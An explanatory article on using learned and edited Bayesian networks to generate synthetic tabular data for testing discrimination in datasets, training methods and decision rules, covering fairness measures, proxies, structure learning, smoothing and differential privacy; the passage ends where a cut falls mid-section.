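# Bayesian networks as generators of synthetic tabular data for testing discrimination in decision systems

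## Discrimination measures and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a probability model that consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has one node for each attribute in a dataset, such as age, occupation or income, and arrows between attributes that depend on each other. Each table gives the probabilities of one attribute's values. After fitting the network to real records about people, a researcher can draw artificial records that resemble the real ones, and can change the probabilities in a table before drawing. To study discrimination, the researcher can set the strength of the link between a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or race, on which the law restricts unequal treatment) and an outcome such as a loan, and then measure how a decision system, or a method for correcting one, behaves.

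Testing on real records instead of synthetic ones is difficult because any real dataset contains one fixed amount of discrimination, and nobody knows how much. A tester can calculate that the women in a bank's file repaid their loans less often than the men, but cannot tell from the file how much of that difference comes from unequal treatment by employers or the bank's own staff and how much has some other source. Nor can the tester tell how a corrective method would perform if the discrimination were milder or worse. Cardoso, Meira and colleagues (2019) start from this difficulty in *A framework for benchmarking discrimination-aware models in machine learning*, noting that researchers disagree about which corrective technique is best, in part because the answer depends on the level of discrimination in the dataset.

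Often the file lacks the protected attribute altogether. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, describe a bank that assesses loan applicants on occupation and savings and wants to know whether its system disadvantages some racial groups. The bank has no data on race because data protection law restricts its collection. An outside auditor has access only to the system's predictions and no records at all. According to Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, because they never collected it, because people decline to give it or because the records are inconsistent. The EU's AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital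 Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, though still only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary".

Even complete records are rarely shared. Howe, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2017), in *Synthetic Data for Social Good*, give 18 months as a typical time to set up a data sharing agreement. They also describe a Seattle study of whether homeless children finish high school on time. The study needed both school and homelessness records, but the usual agreements for each kind of record forbid linking it to any other data.

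### Datasets, training methods and decision rules

A tester can test a dataset for discrimination without a classifier by checking whether recorded outcomes differ between groups.

A test can also evaluate a training method, meaning a procedure that takes in records and returns a classifier. Such methods often include a correction, such as extra weight for women with favourable outcomes. To judge the method, a tester has to train many classifiers with it, on datasets whose discrimination differs by known amounts, and examine the results. The tester can generate these datasets by editing a Bayesian network but cannot obtain them from real data.

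The object being tested can also be a finished decision rule, such as a classifier or program that a bank already uses. How the bank arrived at the rule doesn't matter for this test. The tester applies the rule to a synthetic population and compares its outputs across groups, so the population must be realistic. An unedited network can supply it.

A decision rule is only part of a decision system. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, stresses that automated systems rarely run without human judgement, and that the people a system decides about almost never come from the same population as its training data. In the chapter's example, hiring proceeds through sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, so a test of the screening program covers only one stage.

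### The measures on one table of counts

Suppose a bank has lent to 100 men and 100 women and knows who repaid. It now runs a new decision rule over the same files to see whom the rule would have approved. (The bank has to use past borrowers for this, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, rule approves | 54 | 35 |
| Repaid, rule refuses | 6 | 15 |
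| Defaulted, rule approves | 10 | 5 |
| Defaulted, rule refuses | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The protected attribute $S$ is $g$ for the disadvantaged group (here women) and $\bar{g}$ for everyone else. The recorded outcome $Y$ is $+$ when it is favourable (repaid), and the decision rule's output $\hat{Y}$ is $+$ for approval. The measures are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
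| Outcome gap | $P(Y=+ \mid \bar{g}) - P(Y=+ \mid g)$ | 60/100 − 50/100 = 0.10 |
| Decision gap | $P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid \bar{g}) - P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid g)$ | 64/100 − 40/100 = 0.24 |
| Ratio of favourable rates | $P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid g) \, / \, P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid \bar{g})$ | 0.40/0.64 = 0.625 |
| False positive difference | $P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid \bar{g}, Y=-) - P(\hat{Y}=+ \mid g, Y=-)$ | 10/40 − 5/50 = 0.15 |
| False negative difference | $P(\hat{Y}=- \mid g, Y=+) - P(\hat{Y}=- \mid \bar{g}, Y=+)$ | 15/50 − 6/60 = 0.20 |

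The error differences follow the definitions of Cardoso and colleagues, who subtract in opposite directions for the two types of error so that a positive number always means the rule's mistakes favour the advantaged group. Among people who defaulted in this example, the rule approves 25% of the men and 10% of the women. Among those who repaid, it refuses 10% of the men and 30% of the women.

The outcome gap is a property of the file, so the bank could calculate it before it had a decision rule. The decision gap is a property of the rule and is more than twice as large here. The literature blurs this distinction, partly because it uses several names. Cardoso and colleagues call the difference in favourable rates "disparate impact" whether they calculate it from recorded labels or from predictions. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*,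 treat the decision gap as a violation of "statistical parity", and Tomar uses "demographic parity" for the largest such gap between any two groups.

Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups, but papers score violations of it in different ways. Tomar takes the larger of the two gaps in error rates, which gives 0.20 for the bank's rule. Le Quy and colleagues add the two gaps, which gives 0.35. A reader comparing scores across papers therefore has to check which formula each one used.

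The ratio of favourable rates comes from American hiring practice, where a ratio below four fifths has long served as a warning sign. A ratio of 0.625 clearly fails that test. The four-fifths rule rests on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Justice Department concluded are unlawful and unconstitutional in an opinion of June 9, 2026. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from the federal personnel regulations. Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has proposed rescinding them. The commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes do not affect how the ratio is calculated.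 The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the analysis behind such ratios is a statistical method for comparing groups' outcomes, separate from any particular theory of liability.

A rule that approves everyone has a decision gap of zero and no difference in either error rate, but it is useless to the bank. Because men and women in this example repay at different rates, all three differences can vanish together only if the rule approves people who repay and people who default equally often. A rule that approves exactly the 110 people who repaid makes no errors, so both error differences vanish, but it approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and its decision gap equals the outcome gap of 0.10. To close that gap, the rule would have to approve some people who default or refuse some who repay. Which measure to prefer depends largely on how far one trusts the recorded outcome. Le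 Quy and colleagues note that statistical parity has the weakness of ignoring the true labels. Error rates do use the labels, but if the labels are themselves a product of discrimination, a rule that reproduces them faithfully looks fair by those rates. *Testing discrimination in practice* argues that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and warns against treating a passed test as a certificate.

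### Proxies

Deleting the protected attribute before training or deciding usually fails to prevent discrimination, as the loan example shows. Suppose that 70 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women hold salaried jobs and the rest do casual work. Another lender, which doesn't use applicants' sex, approves every salaried applicant and refuses everyone else. It still approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women, a decision gap of 0.20, because occupation carries information about sex. An attribute that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy.

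Le Quy and colleagues cite postal code as a proxy for race. Cardoso and colleagues use "redlining", an old lending term for discrimination by neighbourhood, to describe the general problem of discrimination through proxies. In their example, a widely used file of American census records has an attribute called "relationship" with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a classifier can still infer the sex of many married people without the sex column. A decision tree they trained without that column had a decision gap of 0.162, compared with an outcome gap of 0.19 in the original records. Deleting every attribute that correlates with sex might leave the classifier with far less to learn from, as Le Quy and colleagues observe.

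A popular way of testing also misses discrimination that works through proxies. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a hiring experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers pairs of invented résumés that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more invitations to interview than Black-sounding ones, which is strong evidence that employers reacted to the names. But both résumés in a pair gave the same neighbourhood, so the experiment could not detect any disadvantage that works through neighbourhood, and the chapter concludes that it probably understates the problem. The equivalent test for a computer program is to change "male" to "female" in each application and see whether the decision changes. The lender that approves only salaried applicants passes this test. Its decision gap appears only when the test population has the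 same relationship between sex and occupation as the real one, so the tester needs a model of how the attributes depend on each other.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network supplies such a model. Its graph is directed, meaning that every link is an arrow, and it has no cycles, so nobody can follow the arrows from an attribute back to itself. The attributes with arrows into $x_i$ are the parents of $x_i$. Each attribute has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplied together, the tables give the probability of any complete record:

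$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Take three attributes from the loan file, with an arrow from sex to occupation and another from occupation to repayment. The formula becomes

$$P(S, O, Y) = P(S)\,P(O \mid S)\,P(Y \mid O)$$

In the first table, half the applicants are women. In the second, 70% of men and 50% of women are salaried. If 75% of salaried applicants and 25% of casual workers repay in the third, the probability that a random applicant is a salaried woman who repays is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19%.

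The missing arrow from sex to repayment represents the assumption that, among people with the same occupation, sex gives no further information about repayment: $P(Y \mid O, S) = P(Y \mid O)$. Statisticians call this conditional independence. In general, given its parents, each attribute in a Bayesian network is independent of every other attribute that is not downstream of it.

Conditional independence is weaker than plain independence. In this model, men repay at a rate of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60 and women at 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.50. The difference equals the outcome gap of 0.10 in the table of counts, even though salaried women in the model repay as often as salaried men. If salaried women repaid less often than salaried men in the real file, the graph would need a direct arrow from sex to repayment, and the third table would need a row for each combination of sex and occupation.

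Le Quy and colleagues learn a network from each dataset they survey and infer bias wherever a path of arrows leads from a protected attribute to the outcome. Such a path helps locate a possible dependence, but the graph alone cannot show how large the gap is. That depends on the probabilities in the network's tables, and a path through tables whose rows barely differ produces a gap close to zero.

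Leaving out arrows also makes the model practical. A full list of probabilities for twelve yes-or-no attributes has 4,095 free numbers, far too many to estimate reliably from most datasets. If no attribute has more than two parents, the network needs at most 48.

This saving can make a test miss part of a decision gap, as the example of the bank without a race column shows. Ramineni and colleagues suppose that the bank holds loan outcomes, savings and occupations, while a census table holds occupation and race. Many different populations would fit both files, so the files alone don't determine how race relates to savings or loan outcomes. One of their solutions is to assume that race is independent of savings and loan outcomes given occupation. This gives the graph of the loan example, with race in place of sex, and lets the tester build complete records. But if people of different races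 in the same occupation have different savings, the synthetic records lose that difference, and the test misses any part of the decision gap that comes from it.

### From private data release to deliberately biased data

Researchers first generated records from Bayesian networks to protect privacy. PrivBayes, a 2014 method, added random noise to a network learned from confidential records, so that the owner of those records could release artificial ones instead. In 2017 Howe, Stoyanovich and their collaborators built the idea into an open-source tool, DataSynthesizer. Both were designed to keep the artificial data as close to the real data as privacy allowed.

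Howe and colleagues then proposed generating "intentionally biased datasets", which deliberately depart from the real data, to test how a method handles them. They observed that data owners hesitate to share data for reasons beyond privacy, including the worry that an algorithm built on their records will discriminate. In their example, the tester of a hiring program creates a cluster of job applicants with similar experience, skills and current positions, most of them white and one Black. If the program rejects the Black applicant and accepts the others, that is evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Howe and colleagues thought such inputs especially valuable for programs bought from an outside supplier, where a tester can do little except vary the inputs and observe the outputs. Existing tools drew those inputs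 at random, which may never produce cases like the one in the hiring example.

They planned three extensions to DataSynthesizer that would do this. Users could edit the distribution the tool had learned from real data. The tool could offer ready-made "pathological" distributions, such as the cluster of similar applicants. It could also insert faulty values, for instance an age of −2, to test whether a system breaks. The paper reports no experiment with biased data, and it does not specify how large an edit should be or how a tester would know that the edited records still resemble real people.

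Two years after the 2017 proposal, which they do not cite, Cardoso and colleagues published the first benchmark that samples its data from networks that were learned and then edited. Earlier researchers had also tested fairness methods on synthetic data, but they generated it from small handwritten models with a few invented attributes.

### Four datasets

Most of the experiments in this field start from the same few files, for which Le Quy and colleagues give the basic figures.

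- Adult, also called Census Income, holds 48,842 people from American census data of 1994, and its favourable outcome is an income above $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS holds 7,214 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, with scores from a commercial program of that name that predicts reoffending; the news organisation ProPublica released the file in 2016, the recorded outcome is rearrest within two years, and the protected attribute is usually race.
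- The Dutch census file describes 60,420 people in 2001 and records whether each has a prestigious occupation, as 62.6% of the men and 32.7% of the women do.
- German Credit has only 1,000 bank customers, from 1973 to 1975, and classes 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men as bad credit risks.

For COMPAS, Le Quy and colleagues code rearrest as the positive class, as is common in prediction work, but the favourable outcome for the defendant is to avoid rearrest. A gap calculated on the positive class therefore has the opposite sign from the outcome gap defined above, and a negative value can mean that Black defendants fare worse.

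## Learning a network from real records and sampling from it

A researcher can build a generator of artificial records from a file on real people by sorting numbers into bins, searching for a set of arrows between attributes, and filling in a probability table for each attribute. The researcher then draws new records one attribute at a time. Cardoso and colleagues do this for the Adult census file with bnlearn, a free library for the statistical language R. Every step loses some information about the real file, and the search for arrows can lose the gap the tester wants to study.

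### Putting numbers into bins

A network that stores its probabilities in tables needs a limited number of values for each attribute, so ages, incomes and working hours have to go into bins. For the Adult dataset, Cardoso and colleagues group ages into bins such as 22–28 and 46–52, and remove some other attributes. DataSynthesizer sets the bins automatically by dividing the range of each numerical attribute into intervals of equal width, as Howe and colleagues explain.

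Binning removes any difference between groups inside a bin. Suppose one bin covers 30 to 39 hours of work a week, and the women in it mostly work 32 hours and the men 38. The network stores only the bin. If the generator draws the exact number of hours evenly from the interval, it does so for women and men alike. A bank that requires 35 hours would refuse most of the real women in this bin and few of the real men, but it would refuse about the same share of both among the synthetic records. Narrower bins reduce the problem but require larger probability tables.

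### Searching for arrows

There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten attributes with arrows without creating a cycle, so no program can compare them all. Instead, the program gives each graph a score, tries small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = \ln P(\text{records} \mid \text{network}) - \frac{k}{2} \ln N$$

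The first term measures fit, or how probable the network makes the real records. The second term is a penalty, where $N$ is the number of records and $k$ is the number of free probabilities in all the tables. Without this penalty, adding an arrow could never lower the score, and the search would end up connecting every variable to every other. The R package pchc uses BIC by default, according to its documentation on Quantargo. Cardoso and colleagues name their search methods but not their score.

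Hill climbing, one of those methods, usually starts from a graph without arrows. At each step the program calculates how the score would change if it added, removed or reversed any single arrow. It makes the change that improves the score most and repeats this until no change improves it.

The loan example from the previous section, with its 200 borrowers, is small enough to follow by hand. The first arrow could connect any of three pairs:

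| Pair | Improvement in fit | Penalty | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and repayment | 25.2 | 2.6 | +22.5 |
| Sex and occupation | 4.2 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Sex and repayment | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 |

The improvement in fit equals $N$ times the mutual information between the two attributes,

$$I(S;Y) = \sum_{s,y} P(s,y) \ln \frac{P(s,y)}{P(s)\,P(y)}$$

which is zero when they are independent and grows as one tells more about the other. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The program connects occupation and repayment first, and sex and occupation second. Then it stops. If men and women in the same occupation repay equally often, a direct arrow between sex and repayment would no longer improve the fit at all, and its penalty would have doubled to 5.3.

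Even without that arrow, the network reproduces the outcome gap of 0.10, because in this file the gap arises entirely through occupation. Reversing the first arrow does not change its score, so several graphs can fit the same records equally well.

Hill climbing can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves, even when two changes together would. Tabu search, the other method Cardoso and colleagues mention, gets past such graphs by accepting the least harmful change and keeping a list of recent graphs that it may not return to. According to bnlearn's manual page for both methods, *Score-based structure learning algorithms*, this list holds ten graphs by default. Both methods allow a variable any number of parents unless the user sets a limit, and the user can specify arrows that the graph must contain.

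### Filling in the tables

Once it has a graph, the program can fill each table by counting. In the appendix of Cardoso and colleagues, the table for income depends on education and on the "relationship" attribute. Part of it gives these probabilities of earning more than $50,000:

| | 1st–4th grade | 10th grade | High school | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wives | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.343 | 0.850 |
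| Husbands | 0.085 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.837 |

One in ten of the wives who left school in 10th grade earned more than $50,000, so their cell holds 0.100.

Every additional parent multiplies the number of combinations that need their own probabilities. Adult has 16 levels of education, six kinds of relationship and 14 occupations. If income has all of these as parents, plus age in ten bins, its table needs 13,440 rows, and the 48,842 people in the file are spread very thinly across them:

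| Parents of income | Rows | Average number of people per row |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 6 | 8,140 |
| Relationship, education | 96 | 509 |
| Relationship, education, age | 960 | 51 |
| Relationship, education, age, occupation | 13,440 | 3.6 |

The averages overstate how many records most combinations have, because people cluster in a few common combinations and leave others nearly empty. This probably explains the zero for wives with at most four years of schooling. The file contains few such women, and none of them had a high income. A network with that zero will never generate a high-income wife with so little schooling, however many records the tester draws.

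Some rows have no people in them, so estimating their probabilities by counting would mean dividing zero by zero. bnlearn returns a missing value for such rows, according to its documentation (*Fitting the parameters of a Bayesian network*). The network may still need these rows when it generates data, because it draws two parents separately if they have no direct link, and can then produce pairs of values that no real person had. The software can fill such a row with equal probabilities. For income, this would give the synthetic people in that row a 50% chance of earning above $50,000, about twice the rate in Adult as a whole.

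In *bnlearn and cpquery* (Chapman, 2017), a user of the bnlearn library asks why some queries on a network return no number. Marco Scutari, who maintains the library, answers that the data are probably too sparse for plain counting, and recommends either a simpler network or "posterior estimates" of the probabilities. Chapman reports that the posterior estimates seem to have fixed the problem.

Posterior estimates are a form of smoothing. The program adds a small number of imaginary people to every cell before calculating probabilities, so no cell is exactly zero and an empty row gets equal probabilities. The user sets the total number of imaginary people through an option that RDocumentation lists as the "imaginary sample size".

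Smoothing also changes the gaps between groups. Suppose that, among people with little schooling, none of 20 wives and 17 of 200 husbands have high incomes, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Adding 0.5 to each cell count raises the wives' rate to 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the husbands' rate to 17.5/201, or 8.7%, which shrinks the difference to 6.3 points. If none of the husbands had a high income either, the same step would create a difference of about two points in favour of the wives. In both cases, the smaller group's rate changes more. A tester who wants to measure gaps therefore has reason to prefer fewer arrows to heavy smoothing, but removing arrows also has a drawback, as the BIC calculation below shows.

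### Drawing records from the Adult network

The program draws each attribute after its parents, since it needs the parents' values to know which row of the table to use. In the Adult network of Cardoso and colleagues, age has no parents, so it comes first. The next attribute is marital status, whose probabilities depend on the age bin. The most common values are:

| Marital status | Age 22–28 | Age 46–52 | Age 70–76 |
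|---|---|---|---|
| Never married | 0.490 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Married, civilian spouse | 0.372 | 0.630 | 0.560 |
| Divorced | 0.087 | 0.206 | 0.081 |
| Widowed | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.265 |

Suppose the program has drawn the age bin 22–28. To draw marital status, it takes a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.490, the person has never married. If it is at least 0.490 but below 0.862 (0.490 + 0.372), the person is married to a civilian. The program draws the other attributes in the same way. If it has drawn "wife" and a high-school education by the time it reaches income, it assigns an income above $50,000 with probability 0.343. The finished row is one synthetic record, and the program starts the next one by drawing a new age.

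This procedure multiplies the same probabilities as the network's formula, so the records follow the network's distribution. Cardoso and colleagues write that the synthetic data also follow the distribution of the original Adult data. That is true only to the extent that every missing arrow stands for a real independence and every probability table is accurate. Drawing more records doesn't correct a wrong independence or an inaccurate table. A million synthetic borrowers from a network learned on 1,000 real ones will give a very precise estimate of the network's outcome gap, but that gap may differ from the population's by several percentage points.

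In Adult, relationship is linked to both sex and income, which Cardoso and colleagues read as evidence that the data are biased with respect to sex. In the part of the income table shown above, however, wives with a high-school education or a doctorate have slightly higher chances of a high income than husbands with the same education. This suggests that the overall gap of 0.19 does not come mainly from differences between wives and husbands. Much of it must come from how men and women are distributed across the relationship categories, including the unmarried ones.

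### How the score can delete the gap under test

The penalty that kept a redundant arrow out of the loan network can also remove an important one. The calculation below is not from the cited papers; it applies the BIC formula to an idealised dataset.

Suppose the file has equal numbers of men and women, and the favourable outcome goes to 55% of the men and 45% of the women. This 10-point gap is the same for every combination of the outcome's other parents, and sex is unrelated to those parents. The mutual information between sex and the outcome is then

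$$I = \ln 2 + 0.55 \ln 0.55 + 0.45 \ln 0.45 \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

Let $q$ be the number of combinations of the other parents' values. An arrow from sex to the outcome splits each of these $q$ rows into one for men and one for women, which adds $q$ free probabilities. The arrow therefore raises the score only if

$$N \times I(S;Y \mid \text{other parents}) > \frac{q}{2} \ln N$$

With 1,000 records, the left side is 5.0. If the outcome has no other parents, $q$ is 1 and the right side is 3.5, so the search keeps the arrow. If the outcome has four other yes-or-no parents, $q$ is 16 and the right side is 55, so the search drops it. In that case, the arrow would have to add 0.055 nats of information per record to be kept, but it adds only 0.005.

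A network without the arrow gives men and women the same 50% chance of a favourable outcome, so the 10-point gap in the real records disappears from the synthetic ones. If some of the other parents are proxies for sex, the synthetic records keep the part of the gap that runs through those proxies. They lose the difference between men and women who are alike in every other respect in the model, which is the part someone looking for unequal treatment would care about most.

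The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $q$, and for a file as large as Adult.

| Combinations of other parents ($q$) | Smallest gap that keeps its arrow, 1,000 records | Smallest gap that keeps its arrow, 48,842 records | Records needed to keep a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 points | 1.5 points | 650 |
| 4 | 17 points | 3.0 points | 3,200 |
| 16 | 33 points | 5.9 points | 15,400 |
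| 64 | 64 points | 12 points | 71,400 |

Six yes-or-no parents are enough to reach the last row, where even Adult has too few records for a 10-point gap to support an arrow. German Credit has 1,000 records, and the share of bad risks differs by 7.5 points between men and women. That would not be quite enough to support an arrow from sex to credit risk, even if credit risk had no other parents.

These thresholds depend on the idealised set-up. A smaller disadvantaged group raises the number of records needed, and favourable rates far from 50% lower it. Chance differences between rows add a little to the measured information, so a real search would keep the arrow with somewhat fewer records when $q$ is large. Chance can also shrink the recorded gap. With 1,000 people from a population whose true gap is 10 points, the recorded gap has a standard error of about three points, so in roughly three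 samples out of ten it would fall below 8.3 points and the search would drop the arrow even with $q$ at 1.

Hill climbing makes the problem worse for a weak but real effect because it adds the strongest arrows first. If occupation, education and savings all predict repayment better than sex does, they become parents of repayment first, and each of them at least doubles the penalty for adding the arrow from sex. The score is still working as intended, because it is meant to find a compact description of whole records. For that purpose, improving the fit by 5 does not justify sixteen extra probabilities.

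A tester can force the arrow into the graph by adding it to the list of required arrows that bnlearn accepts. In the example with 1,000 records and 16 combinations, the outcome's table then has 32 rows with about 31 people each. The gap within any one combination has a standard error of nearly 13 points, so some combinations would show women ahead. The average gap over all 16 is still close to 10 points, with a standard error of about three. Forcing the arrow therefore reproduces the overall gap well enough, but it doesn't reliably show which kinds of applicants the gap affects. A tester who calculates the outcome gap in both the real and the synthetic file before using the synthetic one would catch most such losses, whether or not the arrow was forced.

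### Adding noise for privacy

All of this assumes that the researcher may publish whatever the network contains. A table cell that describes one person can reveal that person's income, so the owners of confidential files often want a guarantee. Differential privacy provides one. It requires a method to include randomness, and it compares two runs of the method on files that differ by a single person's record. In the form that Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, use, a method $A$ satisfies the guarantee if, for any such files $D$ and $D'$ and any set of results $R$,

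$$P(A(D) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in R) + \delta$$

The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, and some methods set it to zero. The number $\varepsilon$ controls the strength of the guarantee. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, including one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the limit is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

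The direct way to achieve differential privacy is to count how many people have each possible combination of attributes and add random noise to every count. With many attributes, nearly all the counts are zero or one, too small to distinguish from the noise. *PrivBayes* (Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues, 2014) addresses this by learning a Bayesian network, with some randomness in the choice of arrows, and adding noise to the network's tables, which have far fewer cells and much larger counts.

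PrivBayes uses a search called GreedyBayes, which, unlike hill climbing, adds attributes to the graph one at a time. At each step it adds the attribute most strongly linked to some set of parents already in the graph, with arrows from those parents. Parents always enter before their children, so no cycle can arise, and attributes can later be sampled in the order they entered. GreedyBayes has no BIC penalty, but it caps the number of parents, often at two or three. With a cap of two, sex usually gets an arrow to income only if a pair of attributes that includes sex is at least as informative about income as any other pair. A weak direct gap can therefore disappear here as well, and collecting more records would not bring it back.

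According to Andrey and colleagues, PrivBayes itself instead caps the size of the table for an attribute and its parents in proportion to $\varepsilon$. A stronger privacy guarantee, meaning a smaller $\varepsilon$, therefore allows fewer arrows in the network and also adds more noise.

DataSynthesizer uses GreedyBayes in its correlated attribute mode. Howe and colleagues give the scale of the noise for each cell as $4(d-k)/(n\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of attributes, $k$ the maximum number of parents and $n$ the number of records. Multiplying this by $n$ gives the average size of the noise as a number of people, which doesn't depend on the number of records. For the 14 attributes of Adult, two parents and the tool's default $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, it is 480 people per cell. The table for income given relationship and education has 192 cells, with an average of 254 people in each.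 The noise is larger than the counts, so the table's income figures for wives and husbands would be mostly random. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10 the noise falls to about five people, which is negligible for common combinations but would still exceed most of the counts in a file of 1,000 people.

When noise pushes a count below zero, the tool resets it to zero. This biases counts upward in nearly empty cells, because it removes the downward errors and leaves the upward ones. Rare combinations become more common, and the rows of a table become more alike than they should be. Gaps should therefore shrink on average, though noise can move a gap either way in a single run.

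DataSynthesizer also has an independent attribute mode for files too small or too large for the network. It adds much less noise at the same $\varepsilon$, about ten people per cell, but it draws every attribute separately. Howe and colleagues show that marital status and relationship, clearly linked in their original data, are not linked in the output. The link between sex and income also disappears. Records from this mode have an outcome gap of about zero whatever the real file contains, so they are useless for studying discrimination. A third mode fills the columns with random values of the right type.

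In *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks*, Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe a revised PrivBayes that they had entered in a 2018 competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. They changed how the method measures the link between two attributes. A single record can shift mutual information by a relatively large amount, so using it requires a lot of noise. The new measure is based on how far the number of people with each pair of values is from the number expected if the attributes were independent, and one record changes it by at most 2. The program computes this measure once for every pair of attributes, adds noise, and builds the entire graph from the noisy values without looking at the confidential file again. It adds parents as long as the resulting table stays below a fixed size.

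The worked example by Bao and colleagues has arrows from age to highest school grade and from grade to income, with ages in five-year bands. After the noise, the table for age gives the band from 5 to 9 a probability of −0.1, which the program sets to zero before rescaling the rest. The noise also makes the tables disagree. The table for age gives people aged 95 to 99 a probability of 0.1, while the joint table for age and grade gives them a probability of zero. If the program drew an age of 97, it could not then draw a grade. Bao and colleagues therefore adjust the tables until they match. In the example, both tables end up giving this band 0.067, which the joint table splits equally between the two grades. The grades of these very old people come from the adjustment and not from any record. In loan data, the same adjustment would supply the loan outcome for a rare combination of race and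 occupation.

Because the noise is added before sampling, the owner can draw any number of records from a finished network without weakening the privacy guarantee. Learning another network from the same file does weaken it, so anyone who repeats the whole procedure many times to see how much the gap varies with the noise has to divide one privacy budget among the repetitions and add more noise to each.

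### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

The methods from the 2010s are still in use. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Structure Learning, Parameter Learning and Inference*, the manual for version 5.2.1 (July 17, 2026), lists hill climbing and tabu search. The package also includes methods that test pairs of attributes for independence and leave out the arrow between two attributes if they find no dependence. These tests, too, can miss a weak gap in a small file.

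Andrey and colleagues compared PrivBayes and GreedyBayes with two newer private methods, MST, which arranges the attributes in a tree, and AIM, which uses undirected links. They first generated data from known networks of six yes-or-no attributes so they could check the results against the truth. With 40,000 records, no noise and equal group sizes, GreedyBayes still often chose a graph that did not fully match the true one, even when its limit on parents allowed the true graph. This is stronger evidence than any comparison on real data, where the correct graph is unknown.

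Andrey and colleagues tested GreedyBayes on nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, comparing every two-attribute table in the synthetic data with the real one. The synthetic data became more accurate as they raised the cap on the number of parents each attribute could have. For white men, the average distance between tables fell from 5.7 percentage points with two parents to 3.3 with four. For Black men and women, it was two to three times as large at every cap. Compared with classifiers trained on real data, those trained on the synthetic records lost more predictive quality with three parents than with two, and the least with four.

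Shaposhnyk, Abid and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Causal Graphs as Categorical Data Synthesizers*, applied DataSynthesizer to a Canadian survey of 54,000 people with disabilities. They also built a network by hand with pyAgrum, a Python library, using expert knowledge and statistical checks to choose the arrows. On their measure of fidelity, where 1 is a perfect match, the handmade network scored 0.998 and DataSynthesizer's correlated mode scored between 0.90 and 0.97. DataSynthesizer's score rose with $\varepsilon$, and at each $\varepsilon$ it was higher with a cap of three parents than with a cap of two. The handmade network had an advantage in this comparison because its tables contained no privacy noise.

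The measure is a poor guide for a fairness tester because it compares one column at a time. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the independent mode scored 0.975, higher than the correlated mode, even though it removes every link between attributes. Shaposhnyk and colleagues left the independent mode out of their ranking because it failed a separate statistical test. For the handmade network, they checked links between attributes and found the strength of each close to the original, but they report this only for pairs that the graph connects with an arrow. A disparity that the graph leaves out would show up in the other pairs, such as gender and the barriers people face in dealing with services.

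## Setting the dependence between a protected attribute and an outcome

Records drawn from an unedited network reproduce, at best, the outcome gap in the real data. To test a method under milder or worse discrimination, the tester changes some of the network's probabilities before drawing records. The change can be as simple as halving one probability, but its effect on the gap depends on where that probability is in the network.

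### Cutting one group's favourable probability

Cardoso and colleagues choose a bias level β between 0 and 1 and cut the disadvantaged group's favourable probability by that fraction:

$$P'(Y=+ \mid S=g) = P(Y=+ \mid S=g)\,(1-\beta)$$

Whatever the favourable outcome loses goes to the unfavourable one, so the two probabilities still add up to 1. Their toy table uses a β of 0.5:

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group, before | Disadvantaged group, after |
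|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable outcome | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Favourable outcome | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The outcome gap rises from 0.17 to 0.27. Cardoso and colleagues leave the advantaged group's column unchanged because they argue that changing both columns would insert the bias twice.

A tester can get the same distribution by drawing records from the unedited network and then changing each favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group to an unfavourable one with probability β. With a β of 0.5, half of the women who would have received a loan are refused. This method also lets the tester keep both the original and the final label for every record, and later check whether a corrective method recovers the original labels.

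The new gap follows from the definition:

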